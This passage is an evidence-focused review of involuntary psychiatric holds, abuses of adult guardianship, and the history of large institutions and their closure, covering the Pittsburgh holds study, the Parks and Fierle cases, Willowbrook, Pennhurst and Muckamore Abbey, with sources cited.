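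The study therefore can't show how holds affect people whom every doctor would detain. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy write that it would be wrong to conclude that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good, though they do conclude that Allegheny County overuses them. Where doctors hold a smaller share of the people they examine, the patients they disagree about are probably sicker, and a hold might help them.

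Patients in judgment-call cases still matter most for many policy decisions. If a county tells its doctors to be slightly more willing to detain, these are the patients whose treatment will change.

### Why a hold might do harm

A hold can make someone lose their job, since many employers treat several days of unexplained absence as quitting. Among the people whose wage records the county could match, a little under half of the sample, holds reduced earnings by an average of $1,128 in the quarter after the examination. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, holds raised the share who used one within a month by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, though this result is only weakly statistically significant.

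Lost earnings probably don't explain most of the deaths. People held for five days or less had no significant fall in earnings, yet their estimated increase in deaths was 1.4 percentage points, at least as large as the increase for everyone in the study.

Lower drug tolerance, which Cabrera raised as a danger of forced addiction treatment, is another possible cause of the increase in deaths. But the increase also appeared among people with no diagnosed substance use disorder, and it grew over several months, whereas a loss of tolerance should matter most right after release. Holds also did not lead more people into outpatient care. Welle suspects that holds make some patients less willing to take medication. Antipsychotic refills did fall after a hold, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

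### Criticism and replies

The fullest published criticism comes from Freddie deBoer, a writer who says that forced treatment saved his life. He argues in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* that the people in hospital were simply sicker. Serious mental illness was indeed more common among those whom doctors held (45%) than among those they released (29%). This would invalidate a direct comparison of the two groups, but the study compares the patients of strict doctors with the patients of lenient ones. deBoer also misreads "judgment calls" as patients about whom two doctors had disagreed.

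His doubts about random assignment are more serious. A strict doctor might end up with the most disturbed patients because of staff schedules or informal swaps. The researchers found that patients' recorded traits, including the reason for the referral, did not significantly predict which kind of doctor they saw, though the same traits did predict whether they were held. This is good evidence, but doctors can see things that aren't in the records. The emergency worker who commented on deBoer's post said that doctors in their department choose their patients, and that some older men ask for the psychiatric cases while some younger women avoid them. If that happened in Pittsburgh, and the doctors who took the hardest cases were also the strictest, holds would look more harmful than they are.

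The method also assumes that doctors affect later outcomes only through the decision to hold. deBoer objects that doctors also differ in the advice and referrals they give. This objection is fairly weak for patients who are held, because a separate team treats them and decides whether to seek an extension. It is stronger for patients who go home, because a lenient doctor might be unusually good at calming people or finding them help. The estimated benefit of release would then include some of the effect of that doctor's skill.

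The analysis also assumes that strict doctors are strict with all kinds of patients, but one doctor may worry most about suicide and another about aggression. When Aftab raised this, Welle replied that doctors' tendencies are fairly consistent across groups of patients. The paper's own figures show only a modest pattern, with positive coefficients of about 0.2 to 0.4, although the small number of patients per doctor would make any real pattern look weaker. More reassuringly, the harmful effects remained when the researchers measured strictness separately for patients reported as suicidal and for those reported as dangerous to others.

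deBoer's last main complaint is that deaths and violent charges are rare, so chance could have a large influence. Welle answers that the results would not be statistically significant if the sample were too small. That does not fully meet the objection, since a noisy study that reaches significance tends to overstate the size of an effect. The result for deaths is also sensitive to some choices. The main measure leaves out deaths among people who had already been charged with a crime. Including them reduces the increase from 1.0 to 0.7 points, which is no longer significant. Two other ways of constructing the instrument give 0.5 and 0.6 points, also not significant. The result for violent charges holds up better, staying between 1.7 and 4.6 points across the main checks, but there was no significant increase in criminal charges of all kinds.

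None of the alternative estimates suggests that holds reduced deaths or violence in doubtful cases. The evidence against a protective effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of harm. Aftab first assumed that a hidden difference between patients explained the findings, but he now thinks they are genuine. He advises doctors to release a patient whenever reasonable colleagues would disagree about a hold.

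### Patients who benefit

The strongest evidence of benefit concerns people who have just tried to kill themselves. *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (2024) examined 196,610 emergency and urgent care visits by American veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, 71.5% of which led to a hospital stay. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, hospitalization was associated with a 6.9% to 9.6% reduction in the risk of another attempt, depending on the diagnosis. Hospitalization was not associated with a lower risk for most patients whose attempt was two to seven days old or who had only had suicidal thoughts.

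This partly fits the Pittsburgh results, since doctors are likely to agree about patients who attempted suicide very recently. But petitions also alleged a suicide attempt in more than half of the Allegheny County judgment calls, so doctors did not always agree even when an attempt was alleged. The veterans' study also covered voluntary stays, and nine in ten of its visits were by men. It relied on statistical adjustment to make the hospitalized and released patients comparable, which is a weaker safeguard than the near-random assignment of doctors used in Pittsburgh.

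deBoer's own recovery is a reminder that an average can hide people whom a hold saves. Welle accepts this, and suggests that some patients respond especially well to medication or treat the hold as a wake-up call. Nobody can yet identify them reliably in advance. The researchers tried to find out whether the effects of a hold varied with a patient's predicted risk, but the results were too noisy to use.

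### North Carolina's reform effort

North Carolina requires two physicians to agree on a hold within 24 hours, after which the person can wait up to ten days to see a judge. In principle, the second examination should catch some cases where doctors disagree, though a tired second doctor may just defer to the first.

Knopf (2026) reports in *'The story is always the same'* that state leaders there are now trying to reduce unnecessary commitments, expand voluntary treatment and improve follow-up care. These aims correspond to the weaknesses that the Pittsburgh study found, particularly that outpatient care did not increase after a hold.

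Other changes in the state could bring more people into the system. After a fatal stabbing on a Charlotte train in August 2025, legislators passed a law requiring courts to send some criminal defendants for a commitment examination. In June 2026 the state House passed a bill that would let suspects under commitment orders get treatment outside psychiatric facilities, according to WSOC TV's *Lawmakers push to allow mental health treatment for criminal suspects* (2026).

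Voluntary care also depends on people having somewhere to live. Federal oversight of North Carolina's program to house people with serious mental illness ended early. *A landmark mental health housing settlement was terminated early* (Knopf, 2026) reports that the program will continue but that advocates still want better services and more housing support. Welle says a ten-day hospital stay in Allegheny County can cost the government as much as six months' rent.

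## The power of guardians and its abuse

A guardianship can give someone else control over almost every part of an adult's life for years, whereas an emergency hold takes away a person's freedom to leave a hospital, usually for a few days. After appointing a guardian, the judge may never see the ward again, so the ward's welfare depends heavily on who the guardian is and whether anyone monitors the guardian's conduct.

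### What a guardian controls

A full guardian of both person and property decides where the ward lives, which doctors she sees and what treatment she gets, and may decide which relatives can visit. The guardian also controls her bank accounts and can sell her belongings and, often with a judge's approval, her house. According to GAO's *Guardianships* (2010), a ward typically loses the right to sign contracts, marry or divorce. Hiring a lawyer requires a contract, so a ward who wants her guardian removed may be unable to choose her own lawyer.

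Relatives often serve as guardians without pay. Professional guardians usually take their fees from the ward's own money, which gives them a reason to do more billable work than the ward needs and to prefer wards with savings. They also write the annual reports and accounts that the court relies on. If the ward complains, the guardian can tell the judge that the complaint is a symptom of her dementia, and in many states can use her money to pay lawyers who argue against her. GAO describes a professional guardian in Washington State who hid an elderly man's will from the court and kept filing motions contrary to his written wishes, to generate $20,000 in legal fees for herself. She received a disciplinary letter but remained guardian to 86 people.

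These arrangements have reasonable justifications. Taxpayers are unlikely to fund guardians for people who have money of their own. Some people with dementia accuse honest relatives of theft, and a guardian who had to pay for her own defense might resign at the first family quarrel. But the same arrangements let a dishonest guardian charge the ward for the wrongdoing and the lawyer who defends it.

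Judges can order a limited guardianship instead. If a man looks after himself but keeps sending money to telephone fraudsters, a limited order might give a guardian control of his savings and leave all other decisions to him. State laws generally favor this form, but judges seldom use it. The 1994 study of 726 cases in ten states found limited orders in only about 13% of them, and nobody has a reliable current national figure. The law professor Lawrence Frolik has argued that judges have practical reasons to prefer a full order, since many wards will get worse and a limited order would then require another hearing and more legal fees.

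A limited order protects the ward only in the areas where it gives the guardian no power. The man in the example could still lose all his savings to a dishonest guardian, but the guardian couldn't move him out of his house.

### Cases from Nevada, Florida, California and New York

Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple in Las Vegas, had a daughter who lived nearby and visited often. A professional guardian named April Parks, whom they had never met, came to their door in 2013 and told them they had to leave. Rachel Aviv reported in the New Yorker in 2017 that Parks had filed an emergency petition, which allowed the court to appoint her without notifying the couple. Parks's evidence included short letters from a doctor and a physician's assistant. She moved the Norths to an assisted living home against their will, and KNPR (2019), a public radio station, reports that she and her team sold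 as many of the couple's valuables as they could. It took the Norths 22 months to get free of her.

Parks later admitted in court that her company had systematically stolen from hundreds of wards, according to the Associated Press (2018). As part of the scheme, she billed wards for taking deposits to the bank in person, filing court papers she could have submitted online, and making extra visits to deliver holiday gifts. One victim, Herman Mesloh, who is blind, said she had isolated him from his wife for six months (Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars*).

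In 2019 a judge sentenced Parks to between 16 and 40 years in prison and ordered almost $560,000 in restitution, according to the Las Vegas Sun. Rudy North said the guardianship had cost him alone more than $1 million. The restitution order presumably covered only what prosecutors could prove she had stolen, not lawful fees or losses on furniture sold for less than it was worth. Nevada has since changed how people enter guardianship, and lawyers from a legal aid center now go to court with them. Previously, some did not know there was a case.

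Rebecca Fierle, a professional guardian in Orlando, Florida, signed an order telling hospital staff not to resuscitate one of her wards, 75-year-old Steven Stryker. Stryker had said that he wanted to live, and his daughter asked Fierle to withdraw the order, but she refused. Staff at the Tampa hospital where he was a patient in May 2019 followed the order, and he died. A judge in Orlando found that Fierle had signed such orders for other wards without permission from their families or the court. County auditors found that a hospital chain had paid her almost $4 million over about ten years. Prosecutors charged her with abuse and neglect over Stryker's death, but the jury at her 2022 trial could not agree on a verdict.

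A review of Fierle's financial accounts would not have revealed the problem with Stryker's do-not-resuscitate order. Bank records can show theft, but a do-not-resuscitate order looks the same on file whether or not the patient wanted it. Since 2020, Florida has generally required guardians to get a judge's approval before signing such an order.

The singer Britney Spears was 26 when a Los Angeles court placed her under a conservatorship in February 2008, after two psychiatric holds within a month. Over the next 13 years she released four albums and performed about 250 shows in Las Vegas. Her father controlled her money and, until 2019, her medical care and personal life. When she tried to hire a lawyer at the start, the judge ruled that she lacked the capacity to do so and appointed one. She paid both him and the lawyers who argued for keeping the conservatorship. The New York Times reported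 that her father received about $16,000 a month and a percentage of the income from some of her shows, so he earned more when she worked.

In June 2021 Spears told the court that her managers had made her perform against her will, that a doctor had put her on lithium, and that the people in charge of her would not let her have a contraceptive device removed. She said she had not known that she could ask the court to end the conservatorship. A judge ended it that November. Her father has maintained that it protected her from ruin, and her finances did recover under it. A woman who can perform several nights a week may still need help managing a fortune, but that need would justify controlling only her money.

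In New York, some private guardianship firms have failed their wards by doing too little. ProPublica's series *The Unbefriended* (2024) covers wards who have no friends or relatives to help them, including the Queens woman whom a judge had placed under guardianship in 2010 to prevent an eviction. Her guardian, New York Guardianship Services, had about 400 wards. ProPublica found that the firm took $450 a month from her meager income while she lived for years in the dilapidated, rat-infested house where it had placed her, often without heat. She also faced eviction again during those years.

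The company has had more than 83 wards per staff member, while leading guardianship researchers regard anything above 20 as a warning sign. One worker quit after six months because she could not keep up. New York City had only 157 court examiners, the lawyers who check guardians' reports, for more than 17,000 wards. The examiners earn a few hundred dollars per case each year and rarely see a ward in person. Four years of reviews were missing from the Queens woman's file. The company called the reporting inaccurate without giving details, and said that examiners scrutinize its accounts. A judge later ordered the woman's former guardian and landlord to pay her and her husband nearly $13,000. In January 2025, ProPublica reported that the state attorney general was investigating guardianship companies, including this one.

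More examiners would help only if judges acted on what they found. Yvonne Murphy, one of the city's busiest guardians, used her wards' money to hire her own home care company. State law bars this unless a judge finds that nobody else is available. In 2015 an examiner warned about the conflict of interest in the case of Martin Chorost, a man with dementia, but the judge let the payments continue. By the time Chorost died in 2019, Murphy's company had received $417,697, more than half his life savings.

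ProPublica also describes a Long Island judge who approved one payment to Murphy's company but required her to disclose any money she received from it in future. The payments in that case stopped. The guardianship scholar Nina Kohn, asked why more judges did not intervene, answered, "The easiest way to reduce the workload is not to look for problems." In 2024 another judge banned Murphy, who had denied wrongdoing, from serving as a guardian because of her handling of a different ward's property.

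### The 2010 federal investigation

GAO chose 20 closed cases from 15 states and the District of Columbia in which guardians had been convicted or found liable. They had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In six cases the court had appointed someone with a criminal record or serious financial problems, and in 12 it had failed to supervise the guardian.

A Missouri taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery became the guardian of a retired antiques dealer and embezzled more than $640,000. Police found the dealer, who was 87 and severely dehydrated, in the driver's filthy basement. In Kansas, a social worker was one woman's guardian, therapist and landlord at the same time, so nobody else was in a position to question him. He and his wife sexually abused residents of their group home for almost two decades. The abuse was discovered because children on a school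 bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. The sentencing judge was convinced that the home would otherwise still have been open.

Courts seldom recovered much of the money. A Colorado accountant who stole $2 million from a 101-year-old woman was ordered to pay more than $2.5 million in restitution, but by June 2010 he had paid $4,366.

GAO also tested whether states would certify unsuitable people as guardians. Investigators invented two applicants, one with $30,000 of debt, a repossessed car and a poor credit score, and the other with a dead person's Social Security number. Both met the certification requirements in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. None of the certifying bodies checked the applicants' credit or noticed the dead person's number. New York required only a four-page form and a one-day course with no test.

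From the 13 states with certification programs, GAO picked four that were easy targets because they did not require fingerprint checks or long training courses. A judge still has to appoint a certified guardian, and companies that insure wards against theft often check the guardian's credit. But GAO found that courts did not always make sure a guardian had this insurance.

### Regulators in California and Pennsylvania

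In 2005 the Los Angeles Times published a series on professional conservators who enriched themselves while judges failed to stop them. California responded with a 2006 law that created the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, which licenses people who are paid to manage the affairs of people outside their family. The bureau lists no disciplinary actions for 2008, 2009 or 2010.

CalMatters found that by April 2026 the bureau had one employee and nearly 900 licensees, and had been without a chief for a year and a half. It received 174 complaints in 2025 and has revoked five licenses since 2022. It can fine someone for late paperwork in about two months, but in 2025 it took more than two years on average to suspend or revoke a license or get someone to surrender it.

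The bureau licensed Donna Bogdanovich in 2011, and complaints about her began within months. Around 2018, someone warned the bureau that she was moving money between clients' accounts, but it closed the complaint because it had no contact details for the alleged victim. Police eventually arrested her after a victim went to them directly. A court suspended her license weeks later, but the suspension did not remove her from her cases. According to the bureau's records, she was still managing 24 cases and $2.8 million from jail. She pleaded no contest to taking more than $1.1 million from her clients.

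Judges in California have also missed or approved questionable payments. Piedmont Exedra's *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband's company* describes payments that a judge had approved in full. In the case of Leyla Zabih, a family agreed not to report her to the bureau if she resigned as conservator. The bureau's rules prohibit such agreements, but a judge approved this one. Zabih then failed to file her final accounts on time. The family asked the judge to report her to the bureau, but the judge crossed the paragraph making that request out of the order.

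CalMatters' *The state says he stole millions from California seniors* covers Gregory Oveross, whom prosecutors charged in May 2026 over the alleged theft of more than $6 million. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say he wrote himself 19 checks worth $670,000 from one client's accounts and left them out of his report to the court. The official form has a column for the number of every check, which would have made gaps visible, but Oveross left it blank and a judge approved the report anyway. The bureau that licenses fiduciaries says it depends on courts to police them, while courts often depend on the bureau. A 2021 law would require judges to notify the bureau when they punish a licensee, but it takes effect only if the legislature funds it, which has not happened.

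Pennsylvania has tried to improve the flow of information about guardians with a statewide Guardianship Tracking System, which its courts have used since 2018. Guardians file their inventories and annual reports online, and the software flags late reports and suspicious entries. Courts can also see alerts that other counties have entered about a guardian. The system would have helped in the case of Gloria Byars, who became guardian to about a hundred people around Philadelphia despite earlier fraud convictions in another state. ProPublica reports that Pennsylvania has also begun requiring professional guardians to pass a certification exam.

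There seems to be no published evaluation of how many thefts the Pennsylvania system has caught or prevented. Software can pick out warning signs like those GAO listed in 2016, such as unusually high fees or excessive spending on vehicles and restaurants, but it relies on what the guardian enters. A guardian who leaves out 19 checks will pass unless the court also compares the report with original bank statements. Financial data also cannot show that a ward's house has no heat. In Nashville, social services workers visit wards, review their medical records and interview their guardians and doctors. This is slower and more expensive, but it could have exposed the conditions in Queens.

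### How common abuse is

Nobody knows what share of guardians abuse their position. GAO collected hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia but could not tell whether abuse was widespread. It could not tell in 2016 either, because the courts' records were too poor.

Dividing the 158 victims by the usual estimate of 1.3 million guardianships gives about one in 8,000, but this can't be used to estimate the true rate because GAO selected only 20 cases. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2023), a single agency in New Mexico embezzled about $10 million, nearly twice the total for all 20 GAO cases. California's 174 complaints amount to about one for every five licensees, but a licensee may have dozens of clients, and a complaint does not prove wrongdoing.

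The known cases are also unrepresentative. They usually came to light because a relative, a police officer or a passer-by noticed something, so abuse of people with no family is probably underreported. But relatives may complain because a guardian has kept them away from someone they were exploiting, or has spent an expected inheritance on nursing care. Reporters and investigators concentrate on professional guardians and large losses, although many guardians are relatives looking after one person with little money.

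The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018) states that most guardians are "selfless, dedicated individuals". That may well be true, but it is an impression, because the same document says that few states can report accurate or detailed data on guardianship.

There are a few studies of ordinary guardians. In one, Andrew Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that nursing home residents with advanced dementia who had professional guardians were about as likely to receive intensive treatment at the end of life as similar residents without them. The study covered only veterans and could not show whether the treatment matched what each person would have wanted. But it gives no sign that professional guardians as a group withhold treatment as Fierle did.

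The Vera Institute of Justice, a nonprofit, estimated that its own guardianship project in New York City saved Medicaid about $2.5 million across 111 clients in 2010. Lower spending does not always mean better care, but much of the saving came from getting clients out of hospitals and nursing homes, or keeping them out, and many of those clients wanted to live at home.

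## Large institutions and their closure

For much of the twentieth century, when a court or a family decided that someone could not live at home, that person usually went to a large public institution, either a state mental hospital for people with psychiatric illnesses or a "state school" for people with intellectual disabilities.

Many of these institutions had begun as refuges. *Halderman v. Pennhurst State School & Hospital* (1978), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, recounts that in the mid-nineteenth century Americans founded small schools, often within towns, where people with disabilities would board for a time, learn skills and go home. By the end of the century, isolated asylums had replaced them. The asylums offered lifelong protection and care, and as the number of residents grew, staff had little time to teach. Few outsiders saw the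 wards, so legislators could cut the budget without many voters noticing.

### Goffman and Rosenhan

The sociologist Erving Goffman spent a year in the mid-1950s at St. Elizabeths Hospital in Washington, D.C., which had more than 7,000 patients. Officially he was an assistant to the athletic director. In *Asylums* (1961) he described the hospital as a "total institution", a category that also includes prisons, barracks and monasteries. People in a total institution sleep, work and spend their free time in one place under one authority. They do almost everything in large groups and on a fixed schedule, under a single plan that is supposed to serve the institution's official purpose.

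Goffman thought that this arrangement wears people down whatever the staff intend. Staff take away a new patient's clothes and belongings, and small things such as a cigarette or a walk become privileges to earn. He used the term "looping" for a cycle in which a patient reacts to a humiliation, perhaps by swearing at an attendant, and the staff treat the reaction as a symptom, which seems to justify further humiliation. Unlike an employee, who can complain about a bad employer at home, a patient has to complain to the people who control his treatment.

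His evidence came mostly from watching one hospital. He gathered few statistics and admitted that he was describing the patients' side, so the book can't show how common these practices were, or how much of a long-stay patient's withdrawal came from the hospital rather than the illness.

The psychologist David Rosenhan seemed to supply harder evidence in *Science* in 1973. He reported that eight healthy people, including himself, had gone to 12 hospitals complaining of voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Every hospital admitted them, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. They then behaved normally, according to Rosenhan, but the hospitals kept them for an average of 19 days. A nurse recorded one man's note-taking as "writing behavior".

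The journalist Susannah Cahalan investigated Rosenhan's study for *The Great Pretender* (2019) and found his hospital record. According to the record, he told the doctor that he had heard noises for months, had put copper pots over his ears to block them, and had thought about suicide. Almost any doctor would have admitted a man who said this. Cahalan could identify only one of the other seven participants. She also found a ninth, Harry Lando, who had liked his hospital and found it helpful. Rosenhan had dropped him from the results. Cahalan suspects that Rosenhan invented some of the other participants, though she could not prove it. The study is therefore not reliable evidence about psychiatric hospitals, and the case against them has to rest on other evidence, including records produced in lawsuits.

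### *Wyatt v. Stickney*

In 1970 Alabama laid off staff at Bryce Hospital, a state mental hospital, because it was short of money. Workers and patients sued, including a teenage patient named Ricky Wyatt. Judge Frank Johnson ruled in 1971 that treatment is the only constitutional justification for holding people who have committed no crime, and that without it a hospital becomes a prison where they can be held indefinitely.

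The case grew to include the Partlow State School, for people with intellectual disabilities. In *Wyatt v. Stickney*, Johnson (1972) held that its residents had a right to "habilitation", meaning the education, training and care that would give them a realistic chance of a fuller life and a return to society. The hospitals had to provide a humane environment, enough qualified staff and an individual plan for each person. Johnson set out 49 standards for Partlow alone, many with staff ratios, and ruled that lack of money did not excuse a failure to comply.

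Alabama offered little resistance. It spent less per patient than any other state, and the case was partly a joint effort by Partlow's residents and administrators to pressure the legislature. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1974. A state could meet a staff ratio either by hiring staff or by having fewer patients, so the ruling also gave states a reason to discharge people.

### Willowbrook

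New York planned the Willowbrook State School on Staten Island for about 3,000 people with intellectual disabilities, according to *Public Hostage*. The National Council on Disability's *Forty Years After The Willowbrook Consent Decree* (2015) gives its capacity as 4,000. By 1954 it was officially overcrowded. State officials then gradually raised the number of residents they allowed, which made the overcrowding look less severe than it was. There were about 6,200 residents in 1969. A hiring freeze that began in December 1970 and lasted almost a year stopped Willowbrook from even replacing staff who left.

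Local newspaper reporters exposed the conditions first. In early 1972 the television reporter Geraldo Rivera took a camera crew inside the institution and broadcast pictures of children lying in their own feces. That March, civil liberties lawyers sued on behalf of the residents.

Judge Orrin Judd visited Willowbrook and heard a week of evidence. His opinion in *New York St. Ass'n for Retard. Child., Inc. v. Rockefeller* (1973) records that one resident had lost an eye and another had lost part of an ear to a bite. Over eight months of 1972, staff reported more than 1,300 injuries, assaults and fights. One attendant often watched 15 or more people in a dayroom, although professional standards called for one attendant for every five residents during the day. Willowbrook had half the doctors it needed, and almost 40% of ward attendants left each year. Only 27% of residents were there on a voluntary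 application, usually made by their parents, and Judd found that even these residents had nowhere else to go.

Judd refused to follow *Wyatt*. He reasoned that New York had not denied anyone release, so it did not owe residents treatment in exchange for their liberty. This is a weak distinction if the residents had nowhere else to go. But he did find a right to reasonable protection from harm, and ordered the state to hire more staff and stop using seclusion. Two years later the state agreed to a settlement. When Judd approved it in *New York State Ass'n for Retard. Ch., Inc. v. Carey* (1975), he accepted that conditions can also harm people by making them lose abilities or preventing them from developing any, which brought his standard close to Johnson's.

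The settlement gave New York six years to reduce Willowbrook to 250 beds, but the state took almost eleven. A lawyer who visited in the early 1980s still saw naked people on the wards. The Minnesota Governor's Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Milestones in OMRDD's History Related to Willowbrook* dates the reduction to 250 beds to March 1986 and the closure to September 1987.

### Pennhurst

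Pennhurst State School, about 30 miles from Philadelphia, opened in 1908 and was overcrowded and understaffed from the start. In the early 1960s it held nearly 4,000 people. Bill Baldini, a local television reporter, exposed its conditions in 1968 in a series called *Suffer the Little Children*. When a lawsuit came to trial in 1977, Pennhurst had about 1,230 residents and 1,500 staff, and everyone agreed that it had improved enormously. Judge Raymond Broderick's findings therefore describe Pennhurst after years of reform.

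The average Pennhurst resident was 36 and had lived there for 21 years. In one unit, staff put everyone to bed by 8:30, woke them around midnight to use the toilet, and woke them again at 5:30 to wait for a 7:00 breakfast. Residents averaged an hour and a half of training or activities per weekday, about 15 minutes of which experts thought useful. Pennhurst had six social workers where the *Wyatt* standards called for 40, and no recreation therapists where they called for 23. Among residents whom staff had tested more than once on social skills, scores had fallen by about 7.5 points on average. Age and illness could explain some of that decline. Broderick thought most of the staff were dedicated and trying hard.

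Earlier judges had ordered institutions to improve, but Broderick decided that Pennhurst could never provide adequate care and that its residents should get services in the community. One of his grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Halderman v. Pennhurst*, was that the state had segregated them in a separate and unequal institution. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected other legal grounds for the order in 1981 and 1984, but the parties then settled, and Pennhurst closed in 1987.

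Another Pennhurst case, *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), set the national minimum for the treatment of committed people. Nicholas Romeo had suffered at least 63 injuries at Pennhurst in a little over two years. The Supreme Court held that committed people have a right to reasonable safety, to freedom from unreasonable restraint, and to the minimal training needed to secure both. Judges must presume that a qualified professional's decision is valid. The ruling required much less of institutions than Johnson had required in Alabama.

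### *Olmstead v. L.C.*

Lois Curtis, who had an intellectual disability and schizophrenia, was a patient at a state hospital in Atlanta. By 1993 her treatment team had agreed that she could live in the community, but the hospital did not move her until 1996, after she had sued. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999) the Supreme Court held that keeping people in institutions without justification is discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A state must provide a community placement if three conditions hold:

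1. The state's own professionals think that a community placement is appropriate.
2. The person does not object to it.
3. The state can reasonably accommodate it, given its resources and the needs of other people with disabilities.

*Wyatt* concerns what an institution must provide to the people inside, while *Olmstead* concerns whether they should be there. *Olmstead* does not require states to close institutions, and its third condition allows delay. A state can defend itself by showing that it has a working plan and a waiting list that moves at a reasonable pace.

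### Muckamore Abbey

The United Kingdom has had several similar scandals. In 2011 an undercover BBC reporter filmed staff assaulting patients at Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol. Six years later, security cameras recorded staff abusing patients at Muckamore Abbey, a hospital in Northern Ireland for people with learning disabilities, many of whom could not speak. A public inquiry reported in June 2026.

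The inquiry found that staff had abused and systematically bullied patients, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity. For years, families had noticed black eyes, grip marks and broken bones. Staff usually told them that the patient had fallen, hurt himself or fought with another patient. The Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry's *Chair's Address Introducing the Report Issued on 18 June 2026* (2026) explains why complaints achieved so little. Wards often dealt with complaints about themselves, so managers never learned how many there were. Investigators wanted corroboration, which patients who could not speak were unable to give, and some families kept quiet because they feared retaliation against their relative.

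Regulators also failed to discover the abuse, despite making more than 100 inspections between 2009 and 2019. They relied heavily on documents and knew that staff behaved differently when an inspector was on the ward. They did not look at the camera footage even after the police had done so. The trust that ran Muckamore combined the hospital's figures with those of its other services, which hid the rise in violence there.

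Plans to close the hospital made conditions worse. From 2001, official policy was to move patients into the community, but the government did not invest enough in places for them to go, according to TheJournal.ie's *Muckamore Hospital abuse inquiry finds ‘profound and deeply troubling’ failures in care* (2026). Managers expected fewer patients, so they froze recruitment and cut activities. Bored patients became more disturbed, and staff responded with restraint, seclusion and sedatives.

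By June 2026, police had reported 124 people to prosecutors over Muckamore Abbey Hospital (Police Service of Northern Ireland, *Statement following Muckamore Public Inquiry*, 2026). Two nurses received suspended sentences in August for ill-treating patients (The Irish Times, *Two nurses given suspended sentences over patient ill-treatment*, 2026). The hospital should have closed in June 2024, but some people were still living there two years later because nobody had found them a home (Challenging Behaviour Foundation, *Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry publishes report*).

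### Why American state hospitals emptied

American state and county mental hospitals held about 559,000 patients in 1955. The number fell to about 475,000 in 1965, 193,000 in 1975 and 72,000 in 1994.

Chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic drug, reached American hospitals in 1954 and made many patients easier to discharge. It is the usual explanation for the fall in the hospital population, but the timing suggests that it was not the main cause. The population fell by only 15% in the first decade and by 59% in the second. In 1965 Congress created Medicaid, which would pay much of the cost of a nursing home but nothing for most adults under 65 in a mental hospital, so states could save money by moving people out. The historian Gerald Grob found that the number of elderly people with mental disorders in nursing homes rose from about 188,000 in 1963 to 368,000 in 1969. Many of these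 patients had moved from one institution to another. Federal disability payments, which expanded in the early 1970s, helped younger patients pay for a room. Lawsuits and stricter commitment laws mattered too, but most came after the steep fall had begun.

### What happened to people who left

The best American evidence comes from Pennhurst. *The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* (Conroy and Bradley, 1985) followed the 1,154 people living there at the time of Broderick's order. They were hard to place because they had spent an average of 24 years in institutions, 86% had severe or profound disabilities, and 40% had been violent toward others. Those who moved to small community homes gained more everyday skills than similar residents who stayed. Most families had opposed the move, but many changed their minds after seeing the results. The care did not cost more overall. Officials may have moved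 the more promising residents first, though comparing them with similar people who stayed reduces this problem. A federal court also supervised the moves closely, which most people leaving institutions could not count on.

Small homes are not automatically safe. David Strauss and colleagues reported in 1998 that people who had left California's institutions died at a rate about 50% higher than expected, although other researchers disputed the comparison. The New York Times' *Beatings, Burns and Betrayal* (2020) found 97 allegations in one year that group home workers had physically abused some of Willowbrook's 2,300 surviving former residents. At a Bronx home, state investigators upheld allegations of abuse or neglect against 13 employees, but none lost their jobs, because union rules let them take their cases to arbitration. Even critics told the Times that many survivors were better off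 than they had been at Willowbrook. *50 Years After a Landmark Lawsuit*, by the New York Civil Liberties Union, which brought the Willowbrook case, reports that a quarter of direct care jobs in New York's group homes are vacant and that the state is again moving people into larger settings.

The most thorough follow-up of psychiatric patients took place in London, where Julian Leff and his colleagues tracked long-stay patients from Friern and Claybury hospitals as both closed. Of the 523 who were alive five years after discharge, about 90% were living in the community. Their symptoms had not changed much, but they had more friends and better domestic skills, and most wanted to stay where they were. About a third had gone back to a hospital at some point. Very few became homeless or committed crimes. Health officials had transferred money from the hospitals along with the patients, most of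 whom went to homes with staff.

### Jails and homelessness

Many people believe that closing hospitals moved their patients into jails and onto the streets. The idea goes back to the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose, who noticed in 1939 that European countries with fewer mental hospital beds tended to have more prisoners. Serious mental illness is certainly common in American jails. Henry Steadman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that 14.5% of men and 31% of women entering five jails had a serious mental illness.

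This does not show that they would once have been in a hospital. The patients of 1955 included many elderly people and women, while most prisoners are young men. Steadman, John Monahan and others compared people entering prison in six states in 1968 with those entering in 1978, at the end of the period when the number of hospital patients was falling fastest. The share who had been in a mental hospital rose only from 7.9% to 10.4%, and it fell in three of the states.

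The economists Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll found no sign of a shift from mental hospitals to prisons and jails between 1950 and 1980, but did find one between 1980 and 2000, especially among white men. They attributed 4 to 7% of the growth in incarceration in those two decades to the loss of hospital places, and the rest to tougher sentencing and other causes. Even so, by their estimate, 40,000 to 72,000 people behind bars in 2000 would probably have been in a mental hospital in earlier times.

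Homelessness follows a similar pattern. The sociologist Christopher Jencks argued that hospitals found housing for most patients they discharged before 1975, but later released sicker people with nowhere to go, just as cheap rooms were disappearing from American cities. Many homeless people with a mental illness today are too young to have lived in the old hospitals, though the old system would have admitted them. In 2016, Petr Winkler and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of discharged long-stay patients from several countries and found that homelessness and imprisonment were rare.

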